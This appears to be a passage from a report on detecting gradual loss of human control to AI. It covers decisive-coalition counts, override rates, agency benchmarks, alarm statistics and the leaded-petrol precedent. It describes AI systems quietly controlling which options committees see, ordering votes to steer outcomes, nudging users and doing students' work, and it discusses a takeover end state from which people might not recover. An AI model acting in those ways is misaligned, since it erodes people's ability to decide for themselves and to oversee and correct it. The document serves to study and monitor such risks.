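Experiments have directly tested only one of the practical rules that follow from this research, the advice to show discrete losses. In a press release quoted by the British Psychological Society, Liu recommends talking about the ice hockey and white Christmases that people lose as winters get warmer. A planning office could record the last year in which its staff ranked the applications themselves, or the last meeting at which the councillors rejected the software's ranking. This may be especially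 useful where people are happy with each step, because it gives them something specific to miss. The office should choose these events in advance, so that nobody can pick the most alarming ones afterwards. However, the experiments used climate charts and did not test how people judge a loss of influence.

The advice to keep old records is inferred from Pauly's fisheries and from Challenger, but it is fairly safe, since nobody can compare the present with a past that left no record. The planning office would need to describe how it worked before the software arrived, including how long decisions took and who could explain them. The O-ring case suggests keeping records of uneventful cases as well as failures, and writing down what people originally expected and why they allowed each exception. Without those reasons and expectations, a record of past approvals can make the next one look routine.

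The records are useful only if somebody compares the present with the distant past. Moore and colleagues' estimates imply that a comparison with five years ago may miss most of a long change, but they didn't test whether a longer comparison would have changed anyone's mind. The case of the volunteer who shut her eyes hardly tests that either. In Liu's experiments, the people with the temperature chart saw the full history and still perceived less change than the others, so a long record may need discrete losses marked on it. A fixed baseline can also mislead, because the starting year may have been unusual.

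The rule of asking newcomers and outsiders is also untested. Gino and Bazerman's result would have been the best argument for the rule if it had held up, since the people who saw the inflated estimates all at once were in the position of a newcomer. Pauly's essay is a reason to be careful about whom to ask. A new recruit who has never worked without the software will take it for granted, just as the young fishers took the depleted sea for granted. The office would do better to ask one of its retired planners, or someone from a town that still ranks its applications by hand.

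## Choosing what to measure and against which baseline

The planning office could keep perfect records of its councillors' votes for ten years and still miss its loss of control, because they voted on every application in both the first year and the last. An indicator is a quantity measured repeatedly to see how much influence people still have. A good one falls when people lose influence and doesn't fall for other reasons. Every indicator proposed so far has gaps, so it helps to know what each would miss before relying on it.

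### Indicators for the economy, culture and the state

For the economy, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, as a category separate from labour and capital. But GDP counts what buyers pay, and AI can be very cheap. If an AI system does half the tasks in an industry at a hundredth of what people charge for the other half, it receives only about 1% of the money. If its price then falls, its share may shrink even while companies hand over more tasks. The measure can also overstate the loss of human control, because AI could earn a large share of GDP by doing routine work under close human direction.

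They also suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes. This comes closer to measuring influence, but someone has to define "major" and "mainly". A board that approves an AI system's recommendation after five minutes will probably report a human decision. Counting only major decisions also leaves out the thousands of minor ones through which a gradual loss of control would happen.

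One proposed indicator for culture is the share of widely consumed content that AI mostly created. It would rise if AI-made songs became popular, but not if an algorithm decided which human-made songs people hear, or if a columnist typed every word herself but got her opinions from a chatbot.

One proposed measure of human control over the state is the complexity of legislation, since people lose control of the law if they can't understand it without AI. However, a very simple, one-sentence law could hand every decision about welfare benefits to an AI system. Tax codes were also hard to read long before AI, so high complexity is weak evidence of a loss of control to AI unless it is rising.

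Averaging such figures into a single index could hide a serious loss if Chai and Railton (2025) are right about agency. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, they describe it as a profile of separate capacities, including planning, making decisions and learning from results, and doubt that a single scale can rank its more developed forms. For example, a town might answer residents much faster while its staff forgot how to draw up a plan, and the average of the two measures might not change.

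### Counting the groups that can settle a decision

At RAND, an American policy research organisation, Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. They look at decisive coalitions, which are groups able to settle an outcome if all their members agree, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose this power when any one member left. Their three measures are:

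- the distribution of decisive coalitions, meaning which groups have this power
- the size of the minimal coalitions
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, meaning how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems.

Take a committee of five people that decides by majority vote. Any three members can settle a decision, and so can any four or all five, but only the groups of three are minimal. The number of ways to choose three members from five is

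5! / (3! × 2!) = 10

Suppose AI systems replace two of the five. Of the ten minimal groups, six now contain two people and one AI system, three contain one person and both AI systems, and only one is all human. People have lost 40% of the seats and 90% of the ways to win without an AI vote.

| AI members out of five | Minimal groups with only people | Mixed groups | Minimal groups with only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
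| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first replacement removes six of the ten all-human groups, so counting these groups gives a much earlier warning than counting seats. But it may alarm people too soon, since four people who agree can still outvote one AI system.

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI can erode people's power to decide together. The first is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the town cuts its committee from five people to three, any two of them can settle a decision, so the minimal coalitions shrink from three members to two. The number of these coalitions falls from ten to three, but their members are all still human. The second is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems gain decision-making power. In the table's example of this, the number and size of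 the minimal coalitions stay the same and only their composition changes. Someone who tracked only one of these measures could miss one of the two changes. The third is agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options that reach the people deciding.

The table assumes that the members decide independently. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives a reason to doubt this for AI: a few companies and models will probably dominate at first, so a few parties may in effect make decisions that millions of people used to make. If the two AI members are copies of one model and always vote alike, they lose only when all three people vote the other way, which is one of the eight ways three people can vote yes or no. An auditor should therefore count independent decision-makers as well as seats.

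### The end state, and whether people could come back from it

The model has a formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring the distance to this state. Social choice theorists have long studied similar structures, including oligarchies, in which a fixed group can settle any question by agreeing, and dictatorships, which are oligarchies with one member. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) notes that each member of an oligarchy can also block a choice the others want.

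We can't tell from this structure alone whether people have lost control. A committee of five people that requires unanimity also has a single minimal coalition, which is all five of them. If five different AI systems held the seats under majority rule, there would be ten minimal coalitions, and people would have no say because none of the coalitions would include a person. Yet the committee would be far from the formal end state. Human influence therefore depends more on who is in the coalitions than on how many there are.

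In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons people might not recover from the end state. The AI systems would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. A count of coalitions doesn't measure skill or cost. Moon and Boudreaux therefore also recommend testing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge.

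*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses two quantities to separate these questions. The first describes, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much effective influence people have at a given time. The second is the probability, under stated conditions, that people keep or regain meaningful influence instead of losing it permanently. Two towns that let AI rank the same share of their planning applications would get the same score on an indicator of present influence. But if only one still employs planners who rank a sample by hand every month, that town has a much better chance of recovery.

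Moon and Boudreaux want policymakers to consider minimum levels of human participation where the stakes are high, such as in democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. In the committee with three people and two AI systems, the rule might be that a motion needs votes from at least two people to pass. One person and the two AI systems could then no longer pass a motion together, and any two people could block one. The public may want stricter limits for some decisions. In a poll by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), 70.6% of people said that AI should never set a criminal sentence, even if it decided more accurately than humans, and 65.8% said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under.

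### When AI chooses the options

Suppose all five committee members are people, but an AI system picks ten of forty planning applications for them to consider. Any three members can approve any of those ten applications, so the committee still has ten minimal groups, all of them human. If all five members would have preferred one of the other thirty applications, they will never find out, and the number of minimal groups will be the same as before the town bought the system. Boudreaux calls this mechanism "practically invisible" for that reason.

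AI can also steer a committee without hiding anything, simply by choosing the order of the votes. Imagine that a town can build a library, a park or a school on one site, and the five members rank them like this:

- Two members prefer the library, then the park, then the school.
- Two prefer the park, then the school, then the library.
- One prefers the school, then the library, then the park.

The library beats the park by 3 votes to 2, the park beats the school by 4 to 1, and the school beats the library by 3 to 2. If the committee first votes on the library against the park, the library wins and then loses to the school. If it starts with the park against the school, the park wins and then loses to the library. If it starts with the school against the library, the school wins and then loses to the park. Whoever sets the order can therefore get any of the three, even when every member votes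 honestly.

Control over options can arise in routine work as well as in committee votes. Carvao, writing about AI in American government, expects agencies to use it for work such as summarising long documents and reviewing comments. He points out that when an agency changes its AI vendor, it may also change what the system picks up, downplays or misses. An agency could test for this by giving the same comments to two vendors' systems and asking a person to read whatever only one of them flagged. Both systems might overlook the same thing, so staff would also need to read a random sample of the original comments.

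Another test is to have people list their own options before they see the AI system's list, then count how many of theirs it left out. Boudreaux does something similar when he uses AI, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) treats the range of actions available to a person as a sign of their agency. It describes simulations in which an AI system nudges a person towards the action it rates most highly, and suggests penalising AI systems for choices that would reduce people's future agency. Counting options would be a poor way to measure that range, since thirty nearly identical applications give a committee less choice than three different ones.

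### Overrides and people who approve without judging

In the RAND interview, Boudreaux says he would look for warning signs in how often people override an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many. He cares most about the trend in each.

The override rate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. If we ignore the cases in which people wrongly overrule good advice,

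override rate = how often the AI is wrong × how often people catch its mistakes

If an AI system is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewers catch half of the mistakes, they override it in 5% of cases. Reviewers who catch every mistake made by a system that is wrong in 5% of cases have the same override rate. If the first group's override rate later falls to 1%, the system may now be rarely wrong, or it may still be wrong in 10% of cases, with reviewers catching only one mistake in ten.

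An office could test whether reviewers are still judging the cases by slipping in some recommendations it knows are wrong. If they reject 45 out of 50, they are still judging, but if they reject only five, they are mostly just approving what they see. Someone would have to make sure none of the planted mistakes took effect. The test would also be unpopular if managers used it to punish staff, who may have stopped checking because nobody gave them the time.

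Short review times can help reveal that people are approving recommendations without examining them. A committee that approves thirty applications in fifteen minutes has spent half a minute on each, hardly enough to read them. A long meeting is weaker evidence of careful review, because people can also spend an hour agreeing with a recommendation. The number of tasks the AI system handles also matters, because the share of its decisions that people override can stay at 5% while it goes from handling one kind of decision to twenty.

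### Testing whether AI models support their users

Researchers can also test AI models directly, without waiting to see what happens to users. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they think support people's ability to shape their own future. For each behaviour, one AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users and another marked the replies. In one test, a student wants help with a statistics problem but asks not to be told the answer. The reply starts with ten points and loses seven if it gives the answer.

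| Behaviour | Average score across models |
|---|---|
| Avoiding manipulation of the user's values | 42.1% |
| Correcting misinformation | 39.6% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39.2% |
| Encouraging learning | 33.5% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33.0% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24.2% |

Newer models weren't always better. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored 89–94% for maintaining social boundaries, which included declining to act as the user's girlfriend or financial adviser, but its Claude 4 models scored 12–24%. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that we can't rely on general progress in AI to increase support for human agency.

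People may reasonably disagree with the marking, though. An experienced user might prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question, and a person who has chosen a companion app may want it to act like a companion. The 468 people who marked 900 of the replies often disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, an individual's agreement with the average of the others was 0.32, while the AI marker's agreement with the human average was 0.58. The AI marker therefore predicted the average opinion fairly well, but that average did not reflect a strong consensus.

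*HumanAgencyBench* used single messages, so it couldn't show whether a model gradually took over during a conversation. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, ran 48,540 six-turn conversations in which simulated teenagers and adults talked to ten recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. For learning and skills, the models showed the helpful behaviours the researchers looked for in 45.9% of evaluations and avoided the harmful ones in only 16.3%. For agency and purpose, the figures were 56.0% and 43.9%. In one conversation, a simulated university student was writing a psychology paper, and the model did the data analysis and interpretation instead of helping the student do it.

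Experts who reviewed a sample judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in about 71% of cases, so these figures don't show that models do this in most ordinary conversations. The marking is also imperfect. The AI judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was one of the ten models tested, and when it judged the same conversations three times, all three verdicts matched in 82.5% of cases. The majority view of outside experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, which is some reassurance.

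Both benchmarks measure how models behave rather than how that behavior affects people. A model might give a student the answer every time, and the student might still learn from working through it. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), which proposes ways to evaluate AI assistants over repeated interactions, says that measuring whether an assistant preserves a user's agency requires a baseline. For a student, that could be how well she solved problems before she had the assistant. Boudreaux says that RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making, which would extend this kind of testing from individual users to institutions.

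### When a measure becomes a target

A measure often stops working once people are rewarded for improving it. If a manager requires staff to override 5% of recommendations, staff can meet the quota by rejecting a few harmless ones at the end of each month. If a law requires three people on every committee, a company can appoint three who approve everything, and its coalitions will still look healthy. Christiano's worry about police forces that reduce complaints by suppressing them applies equally to indicators of influence.

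AI developers can optimize for a score far more systematically than a few reviewers can. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) describes a system that scores possible replies for helpfulness and support for the user's autonomy, penalizes those that encourage dependency or coerce the user, and uses the scores to choose between them. This raised its autonomy score by 0.25 compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and by 0.07 compared with training on preferences. The researchers also built the benchmark themselves. The system may be better for its users, but a higher score on the quantity it was built to improve is weak evidence of that. It would be more convincing if users made better decisions on their own a year later.

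For this reason, Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the benchmark's scores as targets. But they can't enforce that warning on a public benchmark, and companies have an obvious motive to score well. Auditors could keep some tests secret and replace them regularly, but if they replaced them all at once, they could no longer compare results from one year to the next.

### When the question changes

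Even a good measure can become useless for tracking change if its definition changes. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau reworded its question to firms about AI use. The earlier question was about using AI to produce goods or services, while the new one covers any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no to the first and yes to the second without changing how it used AI.

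Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of firms say yes to the old question in October and 17% say yes to the new one in December. Anyone who treated the two figures as one series would report that AI use grew 70% in two months. To separate real growth from the effect of the new wording, the surveyors could ask half of the firms the old question in December and the other half the new one. If 11% say yes to the old question and 17% to the new one, AI use grew by one percentage point and the new wording added the other six.

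Without such an overlap, it is safer to treat the figures as two separate series and compare only within each. Even a correction based on an overlap may become outdated. If firms start using AI mainly for accounts and marketing, for example, the gap between the two questions will grow, and an adjustment from 2025 will be too small.

Scores on agency benchmarks are also hard to compare over time. Models scored 33.5% for encouraging learning in *HumanAgencyBench* in 2025 and 45.9% for showing helpful behaviours around learning and skills in *ImpactBench* in 2026, but the tests are too different for this to count as an improvement. Replacing the AI model that marks the responses could also make new scores incomparable with old ones, even if every test question stayed the same. Researchers should keep the original conversations so that the new model can mark them too.

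Even a steady Census series would reveal little about human influence, because a firm answers yes whether it uses AI to draft one email or to set all of its prices.

### Where to set the baseline

A fixed baseline is a reference level that people set once and keep. It avoids the problem of shifting baselines, but people can still set it too late. The invented series that loses 3% a quarter falls 70% in ten years, but someone who set the baseline at year five would measure a loss of only 46% at year ten and might think there was plenty of time left.

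Some critics think that every available baseline is too late, because public reasoning and political institutions were already in decline before advanced AI. They dispute Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that today's institutions serve people fairly well. There is evidence for these concerns. According to *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, the share of the world's population living in democracies fell from 52% in 2016 (3.9 billion of 7.5 billion people) to 28% in 2024 (2.3 billion of 8.2 billion). In the United States, the share of adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy issues from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most Americans disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lost. CIP describes the people it polled as feeling that their participation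 is pointless.

This evidence shows a poor starting point more clearly than a steady decline in public reasoning. Gilens and Page found that ordinary citizens had little influence decades ago, not that they had lost it. Literacy affects how well people can follow a political argument, but it doesn't measure their power over the outcome. The figures for democracy can jump when one very large country is reclassified, so they may exaggerate how suddenly life changed for most people.

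If people's influence was already falling, as the critics argue, a baseline from 2026 will leave out the earlier loss, and people may aim to restore a level that was never healthy. An earlier baseline mixes the effects of AI with those of everything else that changed. It makes sense to keep both a long series, which shows how far people's influence has fallen, and a separate record from just before each handover, which makes it easier to see what changed with the AI system.

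A poor baseline also leaves room for improvement. In CIP's poll, 77.2% of people said they would be more likely to take part in a community decision if an AI system sent them a personalised report on how the decision would affect their household. An indicator that counted only handovers to AI would miss any resulting rise in participation.

The planning office should average its baseline over several years where it can and write down exactly how it counted each decision. If the software is already in place, the office can reconstruct part of the baseline from minutes and old application files.

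The town should also set at least one standard that doesn't depend on any past year. For instance, it could require staff to be able to process a month's applications without AI and explain every decision to residents. If they can't, the town has a problem, even if staff couldn't have done it in 2016 either.

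## Telling a slow trend from noise and finding its cause

A fixed baseline gives an auditor something to compare each reading with, but she still has to decide how large a gap should worry her. In the invented public body, people's share of decisions starts at 100 and falls by 3% of what remains each quarter. Suppose she measures that share with an error that has a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two-thirds of her readings are within 5 points of the truth. (Checking 100 randomly chosen decisions would give an error of about that size when people make half of them.) The true share falls by 3 points in the first quarter, but her reading has about a one in three chance of going up.

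### Three alarm rules

The auditor could compare each reading with the one from a year earlier and raise an alarm if it is at least 15 points lower. If we ignore measurement error for now, this rule never triggers an alarm, however low the share gets, because the share falls by 11.5 points in the first year and by less in every later year. If the body loses only 1% of the remainder each quarter, the largest yearly fall is 3.9 points.

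She could instead keep the 15-point alarm but compare every reading with the starting value of 100. At the 3% rate, the share falls to 83.3 by quarter 6, which sets off the alarm. At the 1% rate, the alarm doesn't go off until quarter 17, more than four years after the start.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, uses all the readings so far. Each quarter the auditor works out how far the reading is below 100, subtracts 2.5 points, and adds the result to a running total. If the total is negative, she resets it to zero. She raises an alarm when it passes 25.

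total this quarter = max(0, total last quarter + (100 − reading) − 2.5)

The total passes 25 in quarter 5 at the 3% rate and in quarter 10 at the 1% rate. In the slower series, people's share of decisions is 3 points below the start in quarter 3, which adds half a point to the total. By quarter 10 it is 9.6 points below, which adds 7.1 and brings the total to 30.4. The alarm goes off in that quarter, when people still make over 90% of the decisions.

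| Alarm rule | Losing 3% a quarter | Losing 1% a quarter | Average wait for a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points below a year earlier | Never | Never | 59 quarters |
| 15 points below the start | Quarter 6 | Quarter 17 | 741 quarters |
| Cumulative sum above 25 | Quarter 5 | Quarter 10 | 930 quarters |

Summing helps because chance errors partly cancel out, while a real decline pushes every reading in the same direction. Suppose the share had dropped by 5 points and stayed there. You couldn't tell this from a single reading, because its error is typically just as large. Over 16 readings, the shortfalls add up to 80 points, while the errors typically add up to only about 20 (5 × √16). Subtracting 2.5 each time stops small chance shortfalls from building up. Because the total can't go below zero, a run of good quarters can't offset a later decline.

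A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, gives the average time it takes to detect a sudden, lasting drop. For a drop of one standard deviation, here 5 points, a cumulative sum takes about 10 readings, while an alarm that uses only the latest reading takes about 44. With quarterly readings, those waits are about two and a half years and 11 years. The single-reading alarm is slightly faster for a drop of 15 points, so people often use both.

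### How often the alarms would be wrong

The false-alarm figures in the table are for a case where nothing is changing and each quarter's error is independent of the last. The cumulative-sum figure comes from *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook from NIST, the American standards institute. An average wait of 930 quarters is more than 230 years. A reading 15 points below an unchanged baseline is three standard deviations away from it and occurs by chance about once every 741 quarters.

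Comparing with a year earlier gives a false alarm about every 15 years, because both readings contain errors. The "never" in the table is true only of the underlying share, since those errors can still set off the alarm. At the 3% rate, the alarm has about a 31% chance of going off in quarter 4, but it would probably not go off again in quarter 5, and a manager could easily dismiss it as a blip. At the 1% rate, the chance is at most about 6% in any quarter.

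One office would have a false alarm only about every 930 quarters, but a regulator who watched 1,000 offices would get about one every quarter. An alarm at one office therefore justifies a closer look but doesn't prove a decline.

A more sensitive alarm detects a real change sooner but also gives more false alarms. According to NIST, lowering the limit from five standard deviations to four, or from 25 points to 20 here, shortens the average wait to detect a lasting 5-point drop from 10.4 readings to 8.4, but almost triples the rate of false alarms. Adding more rules has a similar effect. Analyse-it's *Shewhart control chart rules*, a software guide, describes a set of extra tests that raises the rate of false alarms from one in 370 readings to one in about 92. The guide recommends choosing the tests before looking at the chart, since anyone who tries enough rules on old data will eventually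 find one that gives an alarm.

The baseline can be wrong too. If the auditor sets it by averaging four early readings, the average has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If it comes out 2.5 points too high, an unchanged share will seem 2.5 points too low every quarter, and the average wait for a false alarm will fall from 930 readings to 38, according to tables from the software company SAS. With 16 early readings, a typical error would be only 1.25 points, and the wait would be about 142 readings. An office that plans to buy an AI system next year should therefore start measuring now, though even a year of quarterly readings gives a rather unreliable baseline.

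### A loss too small to see in one person

Measuring many people can reveal a small loss for the same reason that adding up many quarters can. Suppose test scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and something lowers everyone's score by 5 points. A child who scores 96 instead of 101 seems ordinary, and her parents can't know what she would have scored. But the share of people below 70 rises from about 2.3% to 4.8%, which is about 25,000 more people in a population of a million. The share above 130 falls from 2.3% to about 1%.

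The average is a better guide to whether there has been a loss than the extremes, where changes are most striking. If we compare 1,000 people who lost 5 points with 1,000 who didn't, chance differences between the two averages have a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, so the loss is easy to detect. With ten people in each group, the standard deviation is 6.7 points, and the loss could easily be mistaken for chance.

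These calculations need a group that hasn't lost anything, or scores from before the loss on the same scale. IQ tests often provide neither, because their publishers periodically rescale them to bring the average back to 100. If everyone lost 5 points and the publisher then rescaled the test, the average would be 100 again.

### What happened with leaded petrol

Leaded petrol did this kind of damage to whole generations. In December 1921, researchers at General Motors discovered that a compound called tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking. Thomas Midgley, one of the researchers, and his co-workers soon had symptoms of lead poisoning, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Scientists began to warn about the risk to the public in 1922, a year before leaded petrol went on sale, and the US Surgeon General also warned about it.

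In 1924, workers at refineries that made the lead additive for petrol went violently insane and died. Needleman, in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, writes that workers called the product "looney gas". These deaths were easy to connect to lead because the men had handled it in concentrated form, but it was much harder to show what a little lead in exhaust fumes would do to everyone else over many years. One early critic, quoted in Global Health NOW's *Leaded Gasoline*, called it "a creeping and malicious poison". Many experts gave similar warnings in 1925 at what Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, call the "one day trial" of leaded petrol. Markowitz (1985) treats the dispute as partly about how much risk a society should accept for industrial progress.

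The industry won that dispute for about fifty years. According to *Ethyl lead gas history*, executives falsely claimed there was no alternative to lead, and companies financed sympathetic scientists who came to oversee the standards for judging lead's health effects. The best known, industry spokesman Robert Kehoe, argued that lead was a natural part of the human body and harmless below a certain level. Some American cities and states banned leaded petrol in the mid-1920s, but people later forgot these bans. When Chicago banned it in 1984, the *New York Times* called the ordinance the first of its kind, although the paper had reported on the earlier bans.

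In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Kehoe had mistaken a common level of lead for a natural one, because nearly everybody Kehoe could test already lived in a polluted world. Patterson estimated natural levels from the chemistry of the Earth and concluded that Americans were suffering a "severe chronic lead insult". In the 1970s and 1980s the paediatrician Herbert Needleman linked high levels of lead in children to low IQ and other developmental problems. In one study he measured the lead in shed baby teeth, which gave him a record of past exposure. According to The Conversation's *A century of tragedy*, the lead industry accused both men of fraud.

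The phase-out began in the 1970s, partly because lead clogged the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce air pollution. Lead manufacturers objected to the US Environmental Protection Agency's decision to remove lead from petrol, but an appeals court ruled against them in 1976. The United States banned leaded petrol for cars in 1996, 71 years after the warnings of 1925 and 31 years after Patterson's paper. Needleman said that it took two years to put lead into petrol and sixty to take it out. Most of Europe phased it out between 1998 and 2005.

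### How much harm the lead did

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that over 170 million Americans alive in 2015, more than half the population, had taken in harmful amounts of lead as young children. They put the total loss at 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970 had lost the most, an average of 5.9 points each. If everyone in that group had lost exactly the average, our calculation for a 5-point loss would slightly understate the effect.

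Nobody measured most of this loss directly. A national survey of children's blood began only in 1976, so the researchers estimated earlier blood levels from how much leaded petrol Americans had bought. They then converted blood levels into IQ points using an earlier analysis of children in several countries. The total is given to nine digits but is much less certain than that, though the harm would be minor only if the total were very wrong.

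Lead exposure may have damaged more than IQ. In Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024), McFarland describes an estimated population-wide shift in neuroticism and conscientiousness.

An alarm on national test scores would probably not have caught the loss from lead. Americans' raw IQ scores rose for most of the twentieth century, for reasons researchers still debate, and a loss of a few points only made them rise less. A cumulative sum works when an indicator falls below its baseline, but to detect a loss that only slows a rise, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the lead.

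### Tracing a decline to its cause

After an alarm correctly signals a decline, someone still has to find the cause. A first clue is the last time the cumulative sum was at zero, which gives a rough date for when the decline began, but that date can be far off. In a worked example in *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the average changes after the seventh reading and the sum raises an alarm at the twelfth, but the sum was last at zero at the first reading. An office that relied on that date could blame something that happened a year and a half too early.

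A comparison group is usually much better evidence. Suppose some towns buy planning software and others don't, and every year an examiner gives planners in all of them a few applications to assess without it. In the towns with the software, the average score falls from 80 to 68 over two years. In the others it falls from 80 to 76, perhaps because planning law has become more complicated. The estimated effect of the software is

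(68 − 80) − (76 − 80) = −8 points

This is a fair estimate only if both groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without the software. But a town that is already losing its best planners has more reason to buy it, and its scores might have fallen faster anyway. Comparisons of young workers in jobs exposed to AI with their peers in other jobs have the same problem. Checking that the groups' scores moved together for several years before the purchase helps, but choosing the towns by lottery is better, because a town's circumstances then don't affect whether it gets the software.

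The comparison can also fail because the software affects towns that never bought it. If planning schools cut their courses because they expect AI to take over the work, the towns without software will also find it harder to hire good planners. Suppose this accounts for 3 of the 4 points those towns lost. Then the software's real effect is 11 points, but the comparison gives only 8.

Few governments will keep a useful product from half their towns for long, but most can't install it everywhere at once either. They can test its effects by drawing lots to decide which towns get it first. Suppose a third of the towns start in 2027, a third in 2028 and the rest in 2029. If scores drop about a year after the start in each group, a recession in 2028 is a poor explanation, because it would have hit all three groups at the same time.

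A staggered start works less well when the harm builds up slowly. If planners lose their skills evenly over ten years, the first and last groups will never differ by more than two years' worth of loss, a fifth of the eventual total. That makes the difference much harder to detect. With a standard deviation of 15 points, a study needs about 140 people in each group for an 80% chance of finding a 5-point effect at the usual level of statistical significance, and about 3,500 in each group for a 1-point effect. It would need even more if whole towns were assigned by lot, since planners in the same office tend to resemble one another.

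### Taking the technology away

Researchers can also look for a cause by removing it. The American phase-out of leaded petrol did this nationally, and lead levels in children's blood fell quickly in the late 1970s as sales dropped. McFarland and colleagues found that petrol sales accounted for 93% of the year-to-year variation in the share of children with little lead in their blood. This is less conclusive than it looks, because manufacturers were also removing lead from paint and food cans in those years, and two things that both fall steadily will match closely even if neither causes the other. But there was already good reason to think petrol was the main source.

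The children's blood lead levels fell after the withdrawal, which showed where the lead had come from. The withdrawal didn't show what the lead had done to them, because the damage to their brains largely stayed. The persistence of a harm after its suspected cause is removed doesn't rule out that cause.

A planning office could turn off its software for a month and see how its staff manage. If they do badly in the first week but return to their old standard by the fourth, they were probably out of practice. If they still can't assess an application after a month, the office has lost skills that will take longer to rebuild. Staff may also struggle because the office is set up around the software, with forms that only the software can easily read. To separate this from a loss of skill, the office could have them assess some applications on the old paper forms.

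An office that has used software for six months can switch it off with little disruption, but after ten years, doing so may leave thousands of residents waiting for a decision. The test is therefore hardest to run in the offices that most need it. An office's refusal to try is some evidence of how much it depends on the software.

### When no one is left to compare

By the 1960s almost every American child had taken in lead from petrol. McFarland and colleagues estimate that practically everyone born between 1966 and 1975 had more lead in their blood as a young child than the 2015 threshold for medical attention. Researchers could still compare children who had a lot of lead with children who had less, as Needleman did, but comparing two exposed groups misses much of the harm because lead does the most damage per unit at low levels. A child who goes from no lead to a little loses more than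 one who goes from a moderate amount to slightly more.

The same could happen with AI. Suppose offices stop training junior planners as soon as they buy planning software, however rarely they use it. Offices that use the software every day would then differ little from offices that use it once a week, even if both had lost the ability to train a planner. Someone who compared only these two groups might conclude that the software was harmless.

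Once everyone uses a technology, researchers can still compare the present with the past, but anything else that changed over the same period could also explain the difference. A government could blame falling skills on the pandemic, the schools or an ageing workforce, and nobody could prove it wrong. Researchers can sometimes compare countries that adopted the technology at different times. Leaded petrol took decades to spread around the world and decades to disappear, so countries differed in their use of it for a long time. A company can release an AI system in a hundred countries on the same day, which may leave few such differences to study.

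Researchers therefore have to set up comparison groups while some people still don't use the technology. They need to measure both groups before the software arrives, choose who waits by lottery, and agree in advance how long the wait will last. They also need to record what people use, because staff in an office without official software may consult a chatbot on their phones. If a fifth of them are affected equally that way, a true loss of 10 points will look like 8.

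Keeping a good product from some towns can seem unfair. If the software really does cut a ten-week wait to a day, residents in the comparison group keep waiting ten weeks for the sake of the research. A government could compensate those towns with extra staff, but then it would be comparing the software with a larger planning office rather than with the old one. It might be better to give most towns the software and keep a small group without it for longer, perhaps by asking for volunteers and drawing lots among them. Those towns would still employ planners who know how to do the work by hand and could train planners elsewhere if the comparison went badly for the software.

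## Reading the evidence so far on unnoticed losses from AI use

Researchers have looked for losses from AI among programmers, doctors, chatbot users and young workers. Most of these studies lack random assignment and comparison groups unaffected by AI, which makes their results hard to interpret. Three questions apply to each study: whether people lost anything, whether they noticed, and whether AI was the cause. An experiment on sixteen programmers answers all three, but the loss it found was small. Studies of more serious losses leave at least one of these questions unanswered.

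### Feeling faster while working more slowly

In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, recruited sixteen experienced programmers to work on open-source projects they already knew well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) gives the results for 246 real tasks. METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

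A task that took 100 minutes without AI would therefore take about 119 with it, but the programmer would believe it had taken 80. METR decided at random whether AI was allowed, so AI is the best explanation for the slowdown. The programmers couldn't easily have caught their mistake, since people don't normally do the same task both with and without AI.

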